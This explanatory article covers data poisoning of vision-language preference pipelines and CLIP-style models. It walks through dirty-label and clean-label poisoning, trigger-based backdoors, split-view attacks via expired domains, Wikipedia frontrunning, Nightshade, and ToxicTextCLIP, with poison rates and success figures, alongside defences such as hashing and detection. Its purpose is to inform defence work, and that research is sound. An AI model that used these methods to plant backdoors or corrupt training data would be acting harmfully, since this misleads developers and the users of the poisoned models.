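# Poisoning risks in automatically generated multimodal preference data

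## How preference pairs are made from images without human labels

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text, such as an answer to a question about the traffic light in a photograph of a road junction. Developers train a VLM first on a very large set of images with accompanying text, then on questions with good answers, and often finish with preference pairs. A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on many pairs shifts the model towards outputs like the chosen ones. For VLMs, the usual aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. Image generators also learn from preference pairs, in which the two outputs are images.

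The labeller is the person or model that decides which output is chosen. In the early datasets this was often a person. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) lists a set of 10,000 pairs that crowdworkers ranked and a set of 80,000 that OpenAI's GPT-4V graded. Human comparison is slow and expensive, and annotators disagree with one another, as *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) notes, so developers have increasingly left the choice to software. Few people, sometimes none, then look at any single pair. This matters for security because of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to make the trained model behave as they want. A pipeline that gathers, writes, labels and checks its own examples gives an attacker several places to attempt this.

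### One photograph, two answers

For example, a photograph shows a junction where the traffic light is red. The input, x, is the photograph together with the question "What colour is the traffic light?" The chosen answer, y_c, is "The traffic light is red", and the rejected answer, y_r, is "The traffic light is green". Together they form the preference pair (x, y_c, y_r).

The two answers differ in a single word, which is what a careful developer wants. If rejected answers were also longer or chattier, a model could lower its training loss by learning to be brief, without using the image. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) found that chosen and rejected answers in four earlier datasets differed in length by 15 to 27 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 3 in its own dataset. Models trained on the earlier datasets learned to tell chosen from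 rejected answers suspiciously fast, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the models were learning style instead of content. Training does not distinguish the difference the developer intended from one that got in by accident or one that someone else inserted deliberately.

These pipelines also make wide use of contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, which convert images and captions into embeddings (vectors of numbers that represent them) rather than generating text. Training gives matching images and captions similar embeddings, so the embedding of the junction photograph should be closer to that of "a red traffic light" than to that of "a green traffic light". Many VLMs reuse the image half of such a model to process images, and pipelines use the similarity between image and caption embeddings to filter out badly matched material or, in some cases, to rank captions.

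### Collecting images

Pipelines start with images that other people made. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes web images, with their captions and surrounding text, as noisy but available by the billion. For pretraining, its developers remove pairs with low CLIP similarity, images that are too small or oddly shaped, texts that are too short or too long, duplicates, and material from unwanted web addresses. Preference data more often draws on existing collections. Many of the datasets in the survey by Amirloo and colleagues draw on COCO, a standard research set of photographs.

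Web images can still end up in preference pairs, even if the people who built the pairs never collected any from the web themselves. Some of the images in the 80,000-pair set that GPT-4V graded come from a dataset called LLaVAR, which got them from LAION-5B, an index of billions of images on the open web.

Models can now generate much of the material used to turn images into preference pairs. In *AMALIA-VL*, Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) built a VLM for European Portuguese and took the prompts for its preference pairs from the 4.7 million samples of the preceding training stage. For one part of that mix, they sorted five million images by topic with a contrastive model, sampled 750,000, and had a VLM write several questions about each. This produced 4.8 million questions with answers, which automatic checks for language and consistency cut to 1.9 million. A model from Google's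 Gemma 4 family wrote the answers and a smaller one from the same family verified them, so a mistake common to the family could plausibly pass both.

### Ranking sampled answers

There are three main ways to make a preference pair from an image. In the first, one model answers the same question several times and a second model ranks the answers. Suppose the VLM answers the traffic-light question eight times, saying red six times and green twice. If the second model ranks these answers correctly, a "red" answer becomes the chosen one and a "green" answer the rejected one. When the answers come from the model that the developer is about to train, the pairs are called "on-policy". These pairs are useful because they contain mistakes that this model actually makes.

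Developers give the ranking model different information to judge by. For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance collected prompts with known correct answers, sampled several responses to each, and had existing VLMs check the responses against the known answer. Correct responses in the required format ranked highest, followed by wrong responses in the right format, then wrong responses in the wrong format. ByteDance also collected human rankings, but the latest reward models (models that score outputs) first ranked the responses to guide the annotators.

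Glória-Silva and colleagues relied on a model's judgement alone. Their VLM wrote candidate answers and Gemma4-31B made small edits to improve them, giving 32 candidates per prompt. Qwen3-30B, a model from another family, scored the candidates because the researchers expected Gemma to favour answers it had edited. They had also tried publicly available reward models, but these scored Portuguese answers inconsistently. The process yielded about 100,000 samples.

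Ranking can also happen during training. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small vision-language models that learn from two answers sampled on the spot and ranked by a text-based reward model. These pairs need not exist as a file that someone could inspect beforehand.

### Spoiling a trusted answer

In the second method, the developer takes an answer they already trust as the chosen one and has a language model put an error into a copy. Wadhawan and colleagues, for example, began with a public set of 665,000 training examples and removed those poorly suited to the method, such as multiple-choice questions and text-reading tasks. They sorted the rest into ten kinds of task by keyword, so that a question containing "where" counted as spatial. They then gave GPT-4o the question, the trusted answer and instructions for that kind of task, and it changed only the words that mattered, such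 as changing "four planes" to "six planes". This produced 30,000 pairs. People checked 500 of them and found that 97% met the criteria.

No labeller compares the two answers. The preference label comes from how the pair was made, so it is only as accurate as the trusted answer. If the source dataset wrongly described the light in the junction photograph as green, "green" would become the chosen answer, and an editor told to insert a mistake might well write "red" as the rejected one.

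Meta used this method in 2024 for the image-reading versions of Llama 3. Its developers combined human comparisons with pairs in which the chosen response was text from an existing training conversation and the rejected response was the same text after a language model had added subtle errors, such as a changed object, a changed attribute or a mistake in a calculation. They also reused answers rejected in earlier rounds of sampling as further rejected examples. They trained both a reward model and the VLM itself on these pairs.

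ByteDance's developers decided against using inserted errors to make preference pairs for Seed1.5-VL. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* cites several studies in which a reward model learned to recognise traces of editing and then did poorly on ordinary answers, and *DT2IT-MRM* makes the same criticism. Other projects still use the method. In *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), GPT-5 writes wrong steps for a small search agent, under rules that require mistakes a real small model would make. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) pairs real captions with altered versions for the same image and trains a reward model on these pairs without human labels. The model learned more per pair from this data than from RLAIF-V, a curated public dataset.

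### Weakening the image

The third method degrades the image and leaves the text unchanged. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han et al., 2024) added random noise to an image's embedding and had the VLM respond again. With less information from the image, the model relied more on what is common in text. In one example, as the noise increased, the probability of the word "bear" fell while the probabilities of "person" and "man" rose and eventually exceeded it. The response to the noisy image became the rejected one, and the source dataset's annotation became the chosen one. A VLM given a noisy embedding of the junction image might guess "green" in the same way.

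One of the three source datasets consisted of captions by GPT-4V, so the "ground truth" used for the chosen responses was partly another model's output. A method that doesn't use a model to judge responses may therefore still depend on one.

The right amount of noise is hard to find because too little has no effect and too much makes the model describe the noise. Amirloo and colleagues therefore blocked part of the model's internal access to the image, and used sentence embeddings to check that the new answer differed from the chosen one in meaning, not just wording. Related methods keep one answer and use the degraded image as the rejected half of the pair, as *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) still does. But *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) reports that corrupted images bring limited gains, and that newer methods generate a contrasting image or retrieve one from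 a collection. Retrieval gives outside images another way into the preference data.

### Labelling errors and filters

Model labellers make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested them on collections of pairs with known preferences. On one of these, VL-RewardBench, GPT-5.4 agreed with the reference label on 78% of pairs, Claude 4.6 Opus on 74%, and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B on 66%; chance agreement is 50%. A checklist specific to each image raised the open model's agreement to 74%. Newer judges may do better, but pipelines tend to use small, cheap ones. For example, *Beyond Seeing* (November 2026) uses Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini.

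The choice of pairs matters a good deal for the finished model, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Yu and colleagues started from a VLM that averaged 81.1 on three benchmarks. Training on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered the average to 75.8, while training on pairs selected with the checklists raised it to 82.7.

After labelling, the checklist system applies unusually explicit filters. For the junction photograph, an essential item might be "states that the light is red". The judge scores each item three times, giving no credit, half credit or full credit, and keeps the median. A chosen answer needs full credit on nearly all essential items, and a rejected answer must fail one of them or fall short on at least two. The gap between the two total scores must also exceed a set minimum. The pipeline keeps at most four pairs per question, and no answer may appear more than twice.

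Other filters are simpler. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), software scores answers by their overlap with trusted captions and drops pairs whose scores are close. For pairs of images, where a real photograph is chosen over a generated one, the paper keeps only those in which CLIP also scores the photograph higher, which left 288 of roughly 400. *Beyond Seeing* passes ready-made pairs to its two judges and accepts a pair if either approves. If both reject it, a third model rewrites the chosen answer and a fourth checks the rewrite. Accepting pairs on one judge's approval keeps more data, but it also means that misleading one judge is enough to get a pair accepted.

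These filters test whether another model rates a pair as clear and well formed, or whether the pair agrees with a caption the developer trusts. They do not establish where the image came from. A filter that requires a wide gap between the two answers' scores will remove ambiguous pairs, but it would keep a poisoned pair if the judge confidently scored the worse answer higher.

### Training on the pairs

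Most of the pipelines above end in direct preference optimization (DPO), training that raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. It uses two copies of the VLM. One, π_θ, changes during training. The other, π_0, stays as it was at the start and serves as a reference. For each pair the margin m is

m = [log π_θ(y_c | x) − log π_0(y_c | x)] − [log π_θ(y_r | x) − log π_0(y_r | x)]

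The first bracket is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of "The traffic light is red". The second is the same amount for "The traffic light is green". The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. The logarithms are natural ones.

At the first step the two copies are identical, so both brackets are zero and m = 0. Then σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693, whatever β is. The slope of the loss with respect to m has magnitude β·σ(−βm), which is the pair's weight in the update. With β = 0.1, the starting weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The update raises the log-probability of the "red" answer and lowers that of the "green" one, each with this weight. When the margin reaches 10, the loss has fallen to 0.313 and the weight to 0.027. At a margin of −10, where training has moved the model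 the wrong way, the loss is 1.313 and the weight is 0.073.

If the marks are swapped so that "green" is chosen, the pair has the same weight at the first step, 0.05, but pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction. If correct pairs meanwhile teach the model that such lights are red, the margin of the swapped pair turns negative and its weight rises towards the ceiling of 0.1. This happens because DPO gives more weight to pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees with the marks, so it treats a falsely marked pair like a hard example. This arithmetic covers only one pair, and experiments are needed to find how many such pairs it takes to change a model's behaviour.

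*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so raising or lowering both probabilities together does not change it. Some developers, including Yu and colleagues, add a second term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. If that answer is false, the second term adds to the reinforcement it gets from the original loss.

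The alternative to DPO is to train a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score outputs, and then use reinforcement learning to make the VLM's answers score higher. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as frequent, and Seed1.5-VL follows it. A corrupted pair then affects the VLM indirectly, by changing the scores the reward model gives to answers it was not trained on.

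### The terms of poisoning

The label in a preference pair marks one output as chosen and the other as rejected. Dirty-label poison has the wrong label. For example, the photograph shows a red light, but the chosen answer is "green". Anyone who looks at the photograph can spot the error. Clean-label poison has the right label, but its content has been subtly altered. A person still sees a red light and "red" is the chosen answer, but small changes to the pixels make the model misidentify the image, so checking the labels by hand would not reveal the poison.

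A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A VLM with a backdoor might describe traffic lights correctly in every ordinary test but answer "green" whenever a small yellow sticker is visible on the pole. An attacker can also poison a model without using a trigger, for example to make it misdescribe one person or product in every picture or perform worse overall.

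Two numbers recur in the experiments, the attack success rate and the poison rate. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 100 test photographs contain the sticker and the model answers "green" to 80 of them, the rate is 80%. This means little without the model's rate on the same photographs before poisoning, since even an unpoisoned model makes some mistakes. The poison rate is the number of poisoned samples relative to the size of the training set, but studies measure that size differently. *DPOison-VL* (2026), for instance, adds poisoned pairs to a complete clean set. Adding 250 pairs to 5,000 gives a rate of 5% relative to the clean set and 4.8% relative to the total. The gap is larger at higher rates. Adding 5,000 pairs to 5,000 gives 100% relative to the clean set and 50% relative to the total.

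### Where an attacker could enter

The vulnerabilities below are inferred from how the pipelines work, not from recorded attacks on them. They differ mostly in how much access an attacker needs.

Someone who can only post images on the web has the least control. They don't choose the question or the answers, and their image must pass the first filters and then happen to be included in a preference set. To do harm, the image must lead the answering model to write something false, lead the labeller to prefer the false answer, or contain alterations that affect the VLM during training even though the label is correct.

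An attacker who controls text as well as images has more influence, because the method of spoiling a trusted answer uses existing captions as chosen answers without checking them. Outside text can also become the rejected response. For safety training, Glória-Silva and colleagues took sexual posts from Reddit, used each title as the request and the body of the post as the rejected response, and had Gemma write a refusal as the chosen one, so Reddit users supplied two of the three texts in each example.

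An attacker who publishes a finished preference dataset controls each image, both answers and the label showing which is preferred. Developers reuse such datasets on a large scale. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 400,000 open-source samples in a preference mix of 580,000, after what it describes as simple deduplication and filtering. Glória-Silva and colleagues took 100,000 of their roughly 300,000 samples from the training data of another model, InternVL3.5. A poisoned public dataset could therefore reach several models whose developers never dealt with the attacker.

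Attackers can also poison the data through the models inside the pipeline. A pipeline may use one model to write answers, another to edit them, a third to rank them and a contrastive model to filter, and most of these come from other organisations. An attacker who put a backdoor in the ranking model would not need to insert poisoned pairs, because the model would mark the wrong answer as chosen whenever the trigger appeared in an image.

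## Altered images in web-scale datasets

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker who can only put images on the web often doesn't have to guess which pages a developer will collect. Many large image datasets are public lists of web addresses, so anyone can look up which images future users will download.

### Same address, different image

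LAION-400M lists about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption taken from the web page where the image appeared. Such datasets usually leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later, and gets whatever the server returns that day. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different images at the same address.

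Expired domain names make this attack cheap. Once an owner stops renewing a domain, anyone can buy it and serve new images from the old addresses. The captions don't change, because they are stored in the list. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of them for less than $60 a year. Older lists were generally more exposed, but even COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, contained expired domains on the day it came out, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

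People were also still downloading the old lists. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning error messages instead of images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Few people downloaded the billion-image lists whole, but many drew smaller datasets from them. This is how images from LAION-5B reached the 80,000-pair preference set graded by GPT-4V.

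Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none. In CC3M, a list of 3.3 million images, one domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. But a small, careful swap would be easy to miss among so many harmless changes.

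### Timing a snapshot

Some datasets store copies of the content, which prevents later swaps. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its English articles twice a month, and text datasets draw on these copies rather than on the live site. Anyone can insert a falsehood into an article, but other editors often remove it within minutes, so a falsehood inserted at a random time would usually miss the copy.

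Wikipedia copies its articles on a public schedule and in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. A false edit made shortly before that moment stays in the published copy even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. The researchers call this frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would lower these figures in practice.

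The estimates are for articles, not pictures, although some image lists include many images from Wikipedia pages. To prevent frontrunning, Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a while and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

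### The LAION-400M experiment

Carlini and colleagues replaced some of the images in LAION-400M and trained a contrastive image-text model on the altered dataset to test whether the changes could make it mislabel one particular picture. Such a model classifies a picture by finding the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's own.

For the label "apple", the researchers found 1,000 images that were hosted on domains for sale and had captions containing the word. They replaced all 1,000, or 0.00025% of the whole dataset, with a single unrelated picture, so that the model repeatedly saw this picture with captions mentioning apples. They did the same for nine other labels, using a different picture each time. The attack worked for six of the ten pictures.

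A second version targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of a list of unsafe concepts. The researchers took captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe and replaced their images with harmless pictures. The filter then flagged nine of the ten harmless pictures. An attacker could use this method to make pipelines that clean their data with similar filters discard chosen pictures, though the experiment did not test this.

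Ten pictures is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for six successes out of ten is 26% to 88%. All twenty attacks shared one training run, so its data contained about 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005% of the total. The often-quoted 0.00025% is the poison rate for a single target.

In the experiment, Carlini and colleagues could choose among existing captions but could not write new ones, like someone who buys an expired domain. They replaced the images only in their own copy of the dataset, to avoid harming anyone. The result therefore shows how swapped images affect a model once they are in its training data, but it is weaker evidence of how many would get through another developer's filters. The attack changed how the model classified specific pictures that appeared many times in its training data. It did not make the model misclassify other pictures as apples or respond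 to a trigger.

### Checking images against a hash

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. If a dataset's makers publish the hash of every image, users can hash each file they download and discard any that don't match, including any image that has been swapped.

A strict hash check rejects any image whose file has changed, even if a website has merely resized or recompressed it. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files, downloaded in 2018, with the files at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have cut the dataset to a third of its size, mostly by removing harmless images. The makers of LAION-400M made its hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer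 an accurate model to a secure one.

Perceptual hashes depend on how an image looks, so they tolerate small changes like these and would keep more of the data. But attackers can alter images to fool the hashes, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider them a real defence against swaps.

No hash can show that the original image was harmless. If someone posts an altered photograph in March and a dataset's makers index it and record its hash in April, a developer who downloads it in December will get a match, because the file has not changed since April. Similarly, hashes that the makers add years after a dataset's release cannot reveal a swap that happened before the hashes were computed.

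Old lists of image addresses still matter because developers keep building new datasets from them. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) assembled 103.8 million images for training image generators. About 71 million of these came from LAION, COYO-700M and Conceptual 12M, all published in 2021 or 2022. Many of the lists now come with hashes. *DataComp* (2023) provides SHA-256 hashes with CommonPool, its pool of image addresses, and describes the hashes as a safeguard against poisoning. Baselight's *LAION Pop image classification dataset*, a third-party copy of LAION-POP, also has a SHA-256 hash for each image.

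| Dataset | Hash of the image | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after the researchers' warning | Carlini and colleagues |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 | *DataComp* |
| LAION-POP | SHA-256, according to a third-party copy | Baselight |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only | Carlini and colleagues |
| MMC4-FF and OBELISC, both from 2023 | None at the time of the study | Carlini and colleagues |

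Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, included cryptographic hashes, but nearly all third-party download scripts did not check them. Carlini and colleagues therefore added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

MONET used perceptual hashes to find duplicates, but the hashes were unreliable for flipped or cropped images. It added a model trained to recognise copies, and kept one image from each group of near-identical ones. Removing near-duplicates should weaken the attack tested on LAION-400M, which relied on 1,000 copies of the same image.

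Developers can also look up when a domain last changed hands, as Carlini and colleagues did in their search for past attacks, and could use those records to set aside images from domains bought after the list came out. This would not expose an attacker who had owned the domain all along.

### Nightshade

Some people publish altered images on purpose. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists change their pictures so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them. Its developers say they want "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", as quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), so that buying a licence becomes the better option. They direct it at companies that ignore artists' requests not to collect their work.

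Nightshade produces clean-label poison (defined in the previous section). The tool makes small changes to the pixels of, for example, a dog picture. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, and "dog" is still a correct caption, but the changes bring it closer to a cat in the internal representation an image generator uses during training. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for a dog.

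Image generators train on billions of images, but usually only thousands of these relate to any one subject, so a few altered images can be enough to poison it. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) report that they needed fewer than 100 altered images to control what SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, drew for a chosen prompt. The damage spread to related subjects, so poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "wolf". Poisoning many unrelated prompts at once made the model worse in general. The researchers poisoned these models themselves in the laboratory, so their results are not evidence that Nightshade has harmed a commercial generator.

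There is good evidence that people want Nightshade, but much less about how many altered images are online. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads in the first five days. Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze had a combined total of more than 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). Glaze, which disguises an artist's style rather than the subject of an image, probably accounts for most of that total, since University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* puts its downloads at almost seven million. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a survey of artists, found that 71% of a group of 169 used Glaze, and some artists mentioned Nightshade. None of these figures measures how many Nightshade images have ended up in a training set.

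Developers now have a strong method for removing Nightshade images from their datasets, at least those made with the public version of the tool. Shan and colleagues had tried several filters on Nightshade, with limited success. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the publicly available tool to produce altered images and trained a detector on them. LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It could also remove the alterations, which makes the images usable for training again.

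In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) found that the alterations made by Nightshade and Glaze, unlike random noise, follow regular patterns tied to the picture's content. This helps explain why detection works. Applying one tool after the other made the alterations easier to detect. LightShed's developers could freely study the tool on which they measured its detection rate. An attacker with a private method would not give them that opportunity, although Foerster and colleagues report that a single detector can recognise alterations from several tools.

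### From image lists to preference pairs

Whether a swapped image corrupts a preference pair depends on where the pipeline gets its text. Suppose a dataset lists a photograph of a junction with a red traffic light, and the caption mentions the red light. The domain expires, and its new owner replaces the photograph with one showing a green light. If the pipeline uses captions as trusted answers, the false answer "red" becomes the chosen one, just as it would if the caption had been wrong.

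If a VLM writes the answers after looking at the downloaded image, the mismatch disappears because the text now describes the green light. The same happens when a captioner replaces the web captions, as in MONET. The attacker's image is still in the dataset, but it can do damage only if it misleads a model on its own.

Nightshade alters pictures to mislead image generators, for example by adding hidden cat-like features to a picture of a dog. In tests by Shan and colleagues, replacing the captions with machine-generated ones did little to protect the generators, because the captioner often named the subject a person would see. The altered picture was still paired with the word "dog", so the poison still worked. For a pipeline that makes preference pairs, this is mildly reassuring, since a model that correctly identifies the dog is unlikely to prefer an answer about a cat. University of Chicago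 Magazine also reports that Ben Zhao, who leads the project, sees no potential for Nightshade to interfere with classifiers. But the experiments measured only what image generators drew, not how a VLM ranks two answers about an altered picture.

Preference sets are also far smaller than the lists their images come from. If an attacker controls 0.01% of a list and a developer picks 100,000 images from it at random, about ten of them will be the attacker's. For one of the targets in the LAION-400M experiment, 1,000 of 400 million images were replaced, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain an average of 0.25 replaced images, and about 78% of such samples would contain none. However, developers rarely pick at random, and one who selects images by topic could include many more of the attacker's images if they match that topic.

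## Poisoning a contrastive image-text model

The LAION-400M attack in the previous section scaled up one that researchers had already tested on smaller datasets. It works because a contrastive image-text model learns only from how images and captions are paired. An attacker who supplies enough false pairs can move an image's embedding next to the wrong text. Preference pipelines are vulnerable too when they use such a model to filter or rank captions, or build a VLM on its image encoder.

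### The contrastive loss

Training runs through the dataset in batches of N image-caption pairs. Let s_jk be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image j and caption k, which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The loss for a batch, rearranged slightly from the form in Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, is

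L = −(1/2N) Σ_j [ log( e^(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k e^(s_jk/τ) ) + log( e^(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k e^(s_kj/τ) ) ]

where j and k run from 1 to N. The temperature τ is a positive number that the model adjusts during training, and a smaller τ makes differences in similarity count for more. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image j, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the right image for caption j. The loss is low when every image is much closer to its own caption than to the others.

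Suppose a batch contains two pairs. Photo A is correctly captioned "a red traffic light", and photo B is correctly captioned "a green traffic light". Each photo has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, and τ is 0.1. For photo A, the left-hand fraction is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.881. The other three fractions have the same value, so the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127.

Suppose an attacker has paired photo A with "a green traffic light". The other pair in the batch is correct and matches photo C, which also shows a red light, with "a red traffic light". The model still embeds both photos correctly, with a similarity of 0.3 to the red caption and 0.1 to the green one. But the loss treats the green caption as the right one for photo A, so the left-hand fraction for A is only e¹ / (e¹ + e³) = 0.119. For photo C it is 0.881. Each caption is equally similar to both photos, so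 both right-hand fractions are 0.5. The loss is the average of −log of these four numbers, or 0.910.

The correction is larger when the model appears more wrong. The slope of the loss with respect to s_jj has magnitude (2 − p − q) / (2Nτ), where p and q are the two fractions for pair j. For photo A this is 0.60 in the clean batch and 3.45 in the poisoned one, so the false pair pulls the photo toward its caption nearly six times as hard as the true pair did. It pushes the photo away from "a red traffic light" with the same force. If training continues until A has a similarity of 0.3 with the green caption and 0.1 with the red one, the loss returns to 0.127, which means the model can fit the false pair as well as it fitted the true one.

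In a real model, the similarities cannot move this freely because the same weights produce every embedding. Other photos of red lights, with honest captions, tend to pull photo A back towards "red". But the attacker can repeat the false pair so that training pulls photo A in the wrong direction more often, and the training data may contain no honest pair with photo A itself.

If the attacker repeats a single caption, the model could lower the loss by moving that caption's embedding towards the photo's and leaving the photo's where it is. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, therefore paired the photo with several different captions that all named the wrong thing, so that moving the photo's embedding would be simpler than moving every caption's.

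### The founding experiments

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study poisoning in this kind of model. They trained an open-source version of CLIP from scratch on the three million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and repeated part of the work on 15 million pairs from YFCC. Training one model took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on the YFCC pairs.

In their targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to mislabel one particular picture. The researchers picked a random picture from outside the training set and a random wrong label from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. They then added the picture to the training data with captions that mentioned the wrong label, a method called dirty-label poisoning.

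Three poisoned pairs among the three million, or 0.0001% of the dataset, made the model choose the wrong label 40% of the time. This rate comes from only 32 trained models, so a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 26% to 58%. On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million succeeded 20% of the time.

The backdoor attack's trigger was a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image. The researchers added it to many different training pictures and gave each one a caption naming the target label. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, about half of the attacks succeeded. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so the researchers had to train 32 models for each of three poison rates, which took around 10,000 GPU-hours.

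Two comparisons support the claim that the trigger caused this. First, none of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the training had not simply gone wrong. Second, two random pictures typically had an embedding similarity of 0.1, but the similarity was 0.78 when both had the patch, so the embeddings now mainly reflected the patch.

Carlini and Terzis also tested another common use of these models, in which a developer trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the image embeddings instead of comparing them with text. The targeted attack worked on the probe whenever it worked on the text comparison, which is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training. The backdoor sometimes worked only on zero-shot classification, and the researchers could not explain why.

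Later researchers have reproduced the basic result, sometimes with fewer poisoned pairs. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found that 75 patched pictures in three million gave a backdoor success rate of 95%, compared with about 50% for 300 patched pictures in the original study. They trained for 64 passes through the data instead of 30, used smaller batches, and used set phrases such as "a photo of a banana" as captions, whereas Carlini and Terzis had taken captions from the dataset. Since they trained only one model for each number of poisoned pairs, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered.

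### ToxicTextCLIP

Most later work concentrated on triggers in images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the captions instead. Carlini and Terzis had used any caption that contained the target word, but captions describe much more than one object. If an attacker wants the model to classify a dog photo as a boat, "a boat in a museum, next to a stuffed bear" is a poor choice because half of it is unrelated to typical boats.

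ToxicTextCLIP first ranks the existing captions for the target class by how well the words besides the class name fit that class. It then uses a text generator to write more captions like the best ones, because many classes have too few captions. Both steps use a publicly available CLIP model, so the attacker does not need access to the model they are attacking. The resulting text was more predictable to a language model than the original web captions, which suggests that a filter for garbled text would not remove it.

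For the targeted attack, Yao and colleagues trained on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions and chose 24 target pictures, each with 35 poisoned captions. The poison made up 0.084% of the data in total and 0.0035% per picture. The model mislabelled 23 of the 24 pictures as intended (96%), compared with 15 of 24 for mmPoison, an earlier attack that swaps captions without this selection. An unpoisoned model made none of these mistakes. Leaving out either the ranking or the generator reduced the success rate to between 83% and 88%.

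The difference between 15 and 23 pictures is a reasonable measure of what better captions add, but it doesn't show whether ToxicTextCLIP needs fewer poisoned pairs than the original attack, which reached 40% with only three pairs per target in a larger dataset.

ToxicTextCLIP can also put the trigger in text. The researchers took ordinary pictures of boats and gave them captions about other things, each with a trigger word or sentence added. The model learned to connect the trigger with boats. When they added the trigger sentence to an unrelated search query, a boat picture came first 99% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the unpoisoned model. With a single trigger word, the figure was 93%. The attack does not alter any pixels, so inspecting the pictures would not reveal it.

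Ordinary accuracy barely changed on Conceptual Captions. But on YFCC, which has noisier captions, the targeted attack lowered it by nearly a fifth, from 11.0% to 9.0%. Yao and colleagues suggest that developers could check whether the things a caption mentions are visible in the image, including the background, but they did not test this.

### Why so few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis report that earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary image classifiers needed about 1% of the training data on average, a hundred times the rate in their backdoor experiment. The comparison is a little unfair because Carlini and Terzis used false captions, but the gap remains large when the captions are true. Bansal and colleagues put a patch on 1,500 pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, or 0.05% of their data, and the model then labelled 84% of patched test pictures as bananas.

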